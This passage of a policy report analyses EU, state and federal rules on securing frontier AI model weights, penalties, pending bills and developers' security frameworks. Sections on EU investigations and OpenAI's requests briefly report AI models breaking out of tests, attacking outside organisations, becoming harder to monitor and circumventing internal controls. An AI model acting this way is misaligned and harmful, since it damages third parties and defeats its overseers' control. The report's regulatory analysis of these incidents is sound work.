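In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates these rules to 10 August 2026. For a large company, such an order could cost more than the fine. If a developer earned $2 billion a year in the EU from one model, three months off the market would cost it $500 million in sales. Stopping sales wouldn't itself protect the weights, but the regulation's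 wording seems broad enough for the Commission to order urgent security measures too.

### One broken policy under four regimes

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue promises in its framework to check every 90 days who can access its weights at each of its five data centres. It then makes no checks for a year. All three state laws are fully in force and apply to its models.

The maximum state penalty depends on the number of violations, and none of the acts explains how to count them. The table assumes that each missed check after the first is a "subsequent" violation.

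| What counts as a violation | Number | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year's failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Each missed round of checks | 4 | $4 million | $10 million | $10 million | $24 million |
| Each missed check at each data centre | 20 | $20 million | $58 million | $58 million | $136 million |

Counting each day of the breach separately would produce a much higher total. The first check is due on day 90, so the company is in breach for 275 days, and the three states' maximums would add up to about $1.9 billion. Courts in New York and Illinois would probably reject this method, because those states' acts set the registration penalty "for each day" but don't use those words for breaking a framework. This suggests that the legislatures chose not to make the framework penalty a daily one.

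Counting each missed round as a separate violation seems most natural here, because the company promised to check at regular intervals and failed four times. The company could reply that its single decision to stop checking was one violation. It could also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalised the company once. On that reading, four violations in a first case would carry at most $4 million in New York instead of $10 million.

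Penalties for misleading statements could add up faster than penalties for missed checks, because each statement may count as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under general consumer-protection laws that allow at most $2,500 per violation. The total was so high because the company had made a very large number of misleading communications. If an AI company had falsely told hundreds of customers in writing that it checked access every 90 days, the Attorney General could try to count each letter as a violation.

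The maximum EU fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the states' combined maximum for a single violation. Each state would need to prove 44 violations for their combined fines to exceed it. But to show a breach of the AI Act, the Commission would have to prove that the company's protection was inadequate and that the company was at least negligent, not merely that it broke its own policy. Missing every check for a year would be good evidence, since the Code calls for access reviews at least every six months. A company that promised checks every 90 days and made them every 150 would break the state laws, but its security might still be adequate under EU law.

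RAND's SL4 list includes a security team of about 100 people, which is only part of the cost of strong security. At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, the team would cost a company $40 million a year, before any special hardware. The states' combined maximum penalty for a single violation is less than one month of that cost.

The state penalties alone give a company little financial reason to hire the team. The EU fine gives it a better reason, depending on how likely the company thinks a fine is. If it has a 10% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine, its expected loss is $30 million a year, which is less than the team costs. At 20% the expected loss is $60 million, so hiring the team makes sense if it removes the risk. Most fines would probably be well below the maximum, but the theft itself would also cost the company money.

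The comparison is a little unfair to the state laws, because they don't require anyone to hire 100 people. Their penalties only have to make companies keep their promises. Checking a list of names costs very little, so even a $1 million penalty is a good reason to do it. For expensive controls, a higher penalty wouldn't help much, since a company can switch to a weaker framework.

### Requests and investigations in the EU

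The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to provide adequate protection. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests covered weight security. She said the Commission wanted to know above all how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

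These requests are probably the closest any regulator has publicly come to enforcing a weight-security duty. They weren't accusations, and Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. Some providers didn't get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

A more serious inquiry concerns models that attacked other organisations. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

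In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them and could do so that month or in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

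Lawyers were disputing whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The scope of the exemption matters for weight security, although nobody has alleged that the models stole any weights. If the exemption covers everything a company does with a model before selling it, the Act might not require the company to secure the weights of its newest models, often the ones most worth stealing, until launch. The Commission could respond that recital 115 calls for protection throughout a model's lifecycle. The exemption would also be a weaker defence if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

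In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, called on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend largely on companies' own declarations.

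### Complaints in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. One of its complaints, made in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, because OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

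An Attorney General enforcing a security promise could face the same difficulty, although the dispute did not concern weights. A company can usually offer a plausible narrow reading of its own words, and a court may hesitate to penalise it for choosing that reading. California could reduce the problem by treating an ambiguous promise as misleading if the company knew readers would take it more broadly.

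### Why there are no weight-security cases yet

The lack of cases is weak evidence that developers protect their weights well. New York's and Illinois's laws aren't in force yet, and the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months. In California, a developer generally needn't report a theft until someone has been hurt, so the Attorney General may not know of a violation to investigate. Regulators could also be investigating in private.

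It is also too early to conclude that the laws have failed. A company that has to explain to the Commission how it prevents theft may fix an obvious weakness before it replies, and the public would probably never hear about it.

Staffing will limit how many cases regulators can pursue. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs assumed that at most 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. With 15 companies, the unit would have between two and three people for each, and they have to examine biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as well as weight security.

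New York's AI office has only just begun hiring, though the state's Attorney General has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws, which should make it easier to hire specialists. California's SB 53 has no such charge, so the state's Attorney General will have to investigate some of the world's richest companies with the existing budget unless the legislature provides more money.

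## Federal law: equivalence, preemption and pending bills

No federal statute yet requires frontier developers to protect their model weights, but Congress could pass one that displaces the state duties through equivalence or preemption. Under equivalence, a state accepts compliance with a federal rule in place of compliance with its own. Under preemption, federal law overrides the state's law whether or not the state agrees.

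A federal law on the same subject doesn't automatically override a state's. Suppose Congress gives developers ten days to report a theft and a state gives them three. A developer can obey both laws by reporting within three days, so the state's deadline normally still applies, unless Congress has barred states from regulating the subject or a court finds that the state's rule obstructs the federal one.

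### What California and Illinois would accept

California's equivalence clause covers only incident reporting. Under section 22757.13 of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The federal reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, though it needn't require any report to California. Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

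A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare its intent to the office. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates California's law. But the substitute replaces only the section on reporting. The framework duty, which includes an item on weight security, is in a different section and would still apply.

The Illinois clause is much broader. Section 17 of the engrossed bill treats a developer that follows a designated federal standard as complying with the whole act. It also sets stricter conditions for the federal standard, which must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting. The audit required by the Illinois act doesn't cover incident reporting, so the federal standard would have to go further than the act on this point.

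None of the Illinois conditions mentions weights. A federal law that required strict reporting and audits but not weight security might therefore qualify, if the state agency decided that covering nine of the ten framework subjects was "substantially equivalent". A developer could then argue that Illinois law no longer required it to secure its weights.

That argument should probably fail, because the clause treats a developer as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. The phrase makes most sense if federal compliance counts only for the subjects the federal standard covers. Otherwise, a developer could also escape the act's whistleblower rules, which the conditions don't mention either.

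A federal reporting deadline of ten days would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours. A developer would have to report to New York separately unless the state chose to accept the federal report or Congress overrode the state's law.

### Whether voluntary guidance could qualify

Voluntary federal guidance could qualify in California, because the clause covers a document that "states standards" as well as one that imposes requirements. A company that tells California it will report incidents under such guidance breaks state law if it then ignores the guidance, even though ignoring voluntary guidance normally carries no penalty.

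Illinois also accepts guidance documents in principle, but the document must require audits. Guidance that only recommends them probably isn't enough.

The guidance would also have to include standards for reporting incidents, which both states' clauses require. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a federal bill drafted in June 2026 would have had the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write voluntary guidelines on AI security, including on model tampering. Without incident-reporting standards, such guidelines would not qualify in either state, even if they were very good on protecting weights.

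CIRCIA, the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, is a poor candidate for equivalence too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CIRCIA still has no settled definition of a reportable incident, so a state would struggle to compare it with its own law. CIRCIA is also meant to protect infrastructure in general, not to manage catastrophic risk from AI.

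| Possible federal standard | California: replaces reporting duty? | Illinois: replaces duties under the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines on securing weights, without incident reporting | No | No |
| Voluntary guidance with an equivalent reporting standard | Yes, if the state designates it | Probably not, without required audits |
| A law with equivalent reporting but no audits | Yes, if the state designates it | No |
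| A law with equivalent reporting, risk management and audits | Yes, if the state designates it | Yes, at least for the subjects it covers |
| CIRCIA | Probably not | No |

Both clauses cover only federal standards, so a developer can't satisfy either state's law by sending the EU's AI Office a report under the Code, even though the Code's five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration is shorter than California's.

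### Attempts at preemption

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace a patchwork of state rules, as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In December he issued an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

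An executive order can't repeal a state law. A federal agency can override one only if Congress has given it that power, and no statute clearly gives the FCC power over how AI companies protect or describe their weights. The task force can block a state law only if a court agrees that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. A year after the order, SB 53 is still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

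A lawsuit against the weight-security duties would not be easy to win. Challengers could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, since a framework written for California affects how a company works everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states, although most of the cost fell on out-of-state farmers.

Developers may have a better argument under the First Amendment, because the state laws require them to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. That precedent is weaker for model weights, because a factual description of who can copy a file is much less controversial than an opinion about hate speech. Developers could still raise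 this objection to a disclosure duty, but not to a plain order to encrypt the weights.

Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals have changed considerably in six months. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption.

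The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would have kept the three existing state laws but stopped states from passing new ones on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers, and states might have lost the ability to improve the existing laws. If an amendment counts as a new law, California could no longer have removed the condition that developers must report a theft only if it injures someone.

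By December, the leading proposals no longer included this kind of preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

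These bills are unlikely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could veto them. Preemption could also return if Republicans demand it in exchange for their votes.

### Weight security in the federal bills

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53 but changes several of the words that matter most for weights. Trahan has since revised the bill, so this comparison covers the first sponsors' proposal and may not match the current version.

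| Subject | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the framework must cover | "Unreleased" | "Nonpublic" |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" securing them | How it "carries out" securing them |
| When a breach is a critical safety incident | When it results in death or bodily injury | Whenever it occurs |
| Federal or state minimum for frameworks | None | Regulations within 180 days |
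| Yearly compliance audit | No | Yes |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

"Nonpublic" is a better word than "unreleased" because it plainly covers the weights of a model that a company sells through an interface or licenses confidentially to a bank.

The lower revenue threshold would also cover some well-funded start-ups. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need a framework under this text, but not under the state laws. A company with the same spending but no revenue would still be exempt.

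The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights". Unlike California's law, it does not require that the incident cause injury, so a covert theft by a foreign state would count as soon as it happened. The bill also lacks the danger threshold in New York's original RAISE Act, so an engineer opening an old checkpoint without authorization would also count.

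A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering each listed subject, including weight security. The official could probably require a developer to name the attackers it defends against. It is less clear whether "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" would let the official require the defences to stop those attackers. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards.

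For the largest companies, the July text goes further than an Illinois audit. A licensed independent organisation would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The assessor would judge whether a developer's protections were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its own policy.

The test of adequacy is oddly generous, however. Protections are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could have weaker protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and that theft would cause an expected $2 billion a year in harm. A control costing $100 million a year would halve that harm, so a developer taking reasonable care would buy it. But the benefits outweigh the harm even without the control, so the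 assessor could approve the developer's security without it.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the earlier June draft would also have directed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to audit the measures protecting model weights. This would have given legislators independent evidence about those measures. The state laws mostly do not produce such evidence, though an audit alone would not make a company fix any weaknesses it found.

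The other proposals focus on different problems. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, make models meet government safety standards and require incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues' comparison covers testing, release and the pace of AI development, but not weight security. A licensing system could improve weight security if the regulator made good security a condition of approval. But approval before release would come late, because a thief can take the weights during training.

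SAFE's timetable is also slow. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, after the first Illinois audits are due to start.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve the "tracking and processing of security and safety incidents" involving AI. Better tracking would help officials connect a stolen model with later attacks if someone reports the theft.

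### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

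Good internal controls would make a company more likely to follow its security policy, but they don't guarantee a strong policy. The accord will improve weight security most if its minimum standards include specific protections for weights.

Such a promise can take effect sooner than a statute. The six companies should have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The administration can also press companies to keep their promises, since Hashim and colleagues suggest that it already runs something close to an approval system for new models.

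But a company can break or abandon a voluntary promise without facing a court penalty. The promise also depends on the current administration's interest and binds only the companies that made it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the European Code, are not among the six. A statute applies to every developer above its thresholds, including those that would never have volunteered, and stays in force until the legislature changes it.

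State law could still make parts of the accord enforceable. If a large developer writes the accord's standards into its SB 53 framework, it must comply with them or risk a penalty. If Congress preempted SB 53 without enacting an equivalent rule, the standards would no longer be enforceable in this way.

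## How developers have responded

Few developers have publicly objected to a legal duty to protect their weights. They have complained mostly about copyright, duplicated paperwork and the prospect of different rules in each of the fifty states. Their security policies differ much more than their public positions. Google's policy, for example, covers insiders and well-resourced criminals, while OpenAI's current legal framework names no outside attackers.

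### Who signed the European Code

The European Commission announced about 26 signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The list on the Commission's website has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI. No Chinese developer is on it. Several signatories are small firms, such as the French start-up Pleias, that may never train a model with systemic risk. The weight-security commitment requires nothing of them unless they do.

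xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company wrote that it "supports AI safety". It called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and its copyright rules an overreach. One of the Code's harshest critics therefore accepted the part that covers weights.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Kaplan didn't mention weight security, and his objection is only partly convincing when applied to it. The Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity, so a duty to secure weights is plainly within its scope, though one could argue that a list of 25 controls goes beyond it.

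Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. That concern could apply to weight security, since a Model Report has to describe a company's defences, but it is about disclosing the defences to officials rather than the duty to have them.

### Who backed the state laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, preferring its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description is unfair to SB 1047's provisions on model weights, which required "reasonable" protections and left the choice of controls to the developer.

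OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating the rules of "similar democratic regimes". It noted that it had just announced its intention to sign the Code, and said the Code already created similar requirements. The Code requires more security than SB 53, but signatories send most of the details to the AI Office. If California had accepted the Code in place of its own law, Californians would have lost their right to a published framework.

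Trade associations opposed the bill in more general terms. The Consumer Technology Association warned that SB 53 would drive investment and jobs to places with lighter rules. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition. These changes left the item on weight security intact, but dropping the audits made it harder to check whether developers comply with it.

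The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include IBM and Meta, called the June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act unworkable. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version that Governor Hochul agreed on with legislators in December, while asking Congress for a federal law.

OpenAI changed its position in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was backing SB 3444, a bill on developers' liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic opposed. Experts told Fortune that the bill was markedly weak. MultiState notes that OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, which became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by the time the legislature passed it. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) lists Anthropic as a supporter too and gives the House vote as 110 to 0. OpenAI singled out the bill's yearly audits for praise in an opinion piece for the Daily Herald. California had removed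 similar audits from SB 53 a year earlier to satisfy that bill's opponents.

### State laws as a route to a national standard

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". The idea is that if enough states pass matching laws, companies will follow one set of rules everywhere, and Congress will find it easier to adopt those rules nationally. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes this as a backup plan after the company's push for federal legislation stalled. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was nevertheless pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed audits.

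In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists three elements that states should copy, namely a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. Weight security is not listed, though the framework would presumably cover it. Lehane mentions "strong security standards" only when listing what the federal government should provide.

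Lehane also argues that states shouldn't manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Deciding whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence agency would involve both. There is a good case for leaving that judgment to officials with access to secret intelligence. But no federal law yet assigns it to them, so under OpenAI's approach states would avoid a task that no other American regulator is required to do.

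Matching laws also have the same gaps. If a fourth state copied the first three states' laws, developers could comply more easily, but the state would learn of a theft no sooner than the other three do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for

In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation", in which developers would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models circumventing a company's internal controls.

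These requests would mainly help against self-exfiltration by models. OpenAI didn't ask California to set a minimum level of defence against human thieves or to require developers to report thefts that cause no harm.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller rival might not be able to afford them. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state rules. The advantage to established companies would be small if California put the new duties only on large frontier developers, because companies with revenue below $500 million would be exempt. It would be much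 larger if the duties covered every frontier developer, as incident reporting does. Kimura also accepts that more advanced models may need these protections, whatever OpenAI's motives.

Anthropic has gone further on theft of weights. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals published in June, would require large developers to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" and scaled to the harm a breach could cause. Developers would have to describe the programme publicly in general terms, give a government agency the details on request, test their defences regularly and report to the agency the kinds of weakness they found.

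The same proposal would make any unauthorised exfiltration of weights reportable within 15 days, even if it caused no injury. Deliberate, malicious modification would also be reportable, but unauthorised access alone would not.

This is a considerable change from Anthropic's position in 2025, when it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure. A duty to be "robust" requires a company to achieve a result but lets it choose the controls, so the duty is consistent with Anthropic's dislike of technical mandates. Anthropic would also oppose federal preemption of state law unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as those Anthropic has proposed.

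### What the frameworks promise about weights

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two policies. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers weight protection, to comply with SB 53 and other laws. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its framework under the Code, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach. Google has a single document. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes this and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need to separate theirs.

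A company with two documents can try to keep its more ambitious promises out of the one it must legally follow. However, a policy labeled voluntary could still meet SB 53's definition of a framework, and the ban on misleading statements applies to it either way.

The table compares six developers. Anthropic's row lists the attackers and security standard from the May 2025 version of its voluntary policy, and Meta's row is based on its first framework, from February 2025. Cohere, a Canadian company, has signed the Code.

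| Developer | Attackers named | Security level | Examples of controls | What triggers stronger security | Direction since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state programmes | ASL-3, on its own scale | Two-person approval, limits on outgoing data | Model reaches a capability threshold | Voluntary policy looser |
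| OpenAI | Insiders only | None | Encryption, multi-party approval, sandboxes | No step specific to security | Unclear; new legal framework |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders, well-resourced non-state groups | RAND SL2 "plus", for misuse risks | Background checks, insider-risk teams, threat hunting | Model reaches a critical capability level | Tighter |
| Meta | None specifically | None | Access limited to a small group | Model reaches high or critical risk | Tighter, according to Meta |
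| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | None | General security standards, measures against distillation | No step specific to security | Unclear |
| Cohere | Insiders and outsiders in general | None | Multi-factor authentication, temporary access | No capability thresholds | Unclear |

#### Attackers

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the fullest list of attackers to defend against. It includes state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which excludes a spy agency trying to steal from Anthropic in particular. It includes all corporate espionage teams, but *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes whether the company can defend against them, since they could work for Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

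OpenAI's framework has a section on insiders but doesn't specify which outside attackers its defences should stop. OpenAI may have a Security Goal that it has described only to the AI Office, but a Californian reading the framework can't tell whether the company is trying to stop a lone hacker or a foreign government.

xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* makes a short, bold claim: its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This is legally riskier than a list of procedures, but it tells the public more about what xAI thinks its defences can do.

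#### Controls

The four headings in OpenAI's list cover the same subjects as Appendices 4.2 to 4.5 of the Code, in the same order: unreleased weights, interface access, insider threats and security assurance. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, limits the rate of access through interfaces, screens staff and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections.

OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in places. It promises "regular review" of interface access instead of the Code's six-monthly checks, and says it "may" monitor and log new grants of access. It doesn't mention a registry of copies or confidential computing, though it describes its list as non-exhaustive. An investigator could still test some of the promises. Unencrypted weights on a server would show a breach, but a gap of eight months since OpenAI last reviewed access might not.

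OpenAI's one short table entry on encryption and access controls may not satisfy New York's "in detail" requirement, which applies from 1 January 2027. The company could add the number of people with direct access to the weights, or the longest gap between reviews.

Anthropic has published more specific plans. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned in October 2024 to end permanent high-level access to weights. Engineers would get temporary access only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and scan software from outside suppliers for known flaws. The scanning addresses a danger that is mostly missing from the Code's list. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

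Meta's first framework promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from theft, but for models at critical risk it promised this only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company could use the commercial condition to reject a control that the public badly needed.

#### Triggers

Google and Anthropic increase security as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When tests suggest a model is approaching one, Google assesses the risk and prepares a response.

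Google's framework recommends security levels, but Google can continue with weaker security if it judges the protection "adequate". One of the framework's examples of adequate protection is security that matches what similar models receive, so weak protection could qualify if it were common enough. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. These exceptions make it difficult to show that Google has broken its framework, even though the recommended levels look firm.

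OpenAI's legal framework has tiers of dangerous capability but doesn't connect them to levels of weight security. Its Preparedness Framework connects them loosely, by requiring "appropriate security controls" during the development of models with high capability. Cohere has no capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Cohere's framework focuses on risks such as malware and unlawful discrimination.

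### Tighter at Google, looser at Anthropic

Google's April 2026 update is the clearest case of a developer strengthening its promises after the laws began to apply. Earlier versions recommended RAND's SL2 for misuse risks. The update adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including simulated attacks by such groups and a 24-hour response team. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as especially valuable because of growing concern about insiders.

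The additions closely match the Code's minimum Security Goal. Google had signed the Code by August 2025, but the framework it published that September still recommended only SL2, a level meant for a much weaker attacker, for these risks. For about seven months, Google's public policy fell short of the goal it had accepted, though its actual defences may have been stronger throughout.

Anthropic loosened its security commitments, partly before the laws applied. On 14 May 2025 it made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats the standard must protect against. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Later that month it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

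Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The old version committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some protections, including a RAND security level, now depend on other companies matching them. Anthropic argues that if it adopted these protections alone, it might fall behind less careful rivals, which would make the world less safe. It now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

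Google makes a similar argument in its framework, that some of its measures will protect society only if every relevant company adopts them. This is less persuasive for weights than for some other safeguards, because keeping one dangerous model away from criminals is useful even if another company is careless, unless that company's model is just as dangerous. But the argument about competition is a good reason for a legal minimum. If companies would accept stronger security when their rivals had to pay for it too, a common rule could get them to adopt it where voluntary promises can't.

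In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls its April 2026 framework "more rigorous." Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the risks in the first version, which makes self-exfiltration harder to ignore. Meta is also returning to open models. It promised in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Theft matters much less once anyone can download a model, so Meta needs to secure such models mainly in the months before release. Publishing the weights could also allow other companies' weaker models to qualify for the Code's exemption.

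### What comparisons of documents can show

Comparing the Code with companies' existing documents helps to separate new promises from old ones. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. They collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports on individual models. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

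This is good evidence that the drafters didn't invent most of the Code, but weaker evidence that the industry already met it. Five companies out of more than a dozen may be a minority, and a passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it. For example, "We restrict access to weights" is relevant to a rule about two-person approval, but a company could write it without requiring two people to approve access. Stelling and colleagues expressly say that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance. They also studied the third draft, which still had the SL3 minimum.

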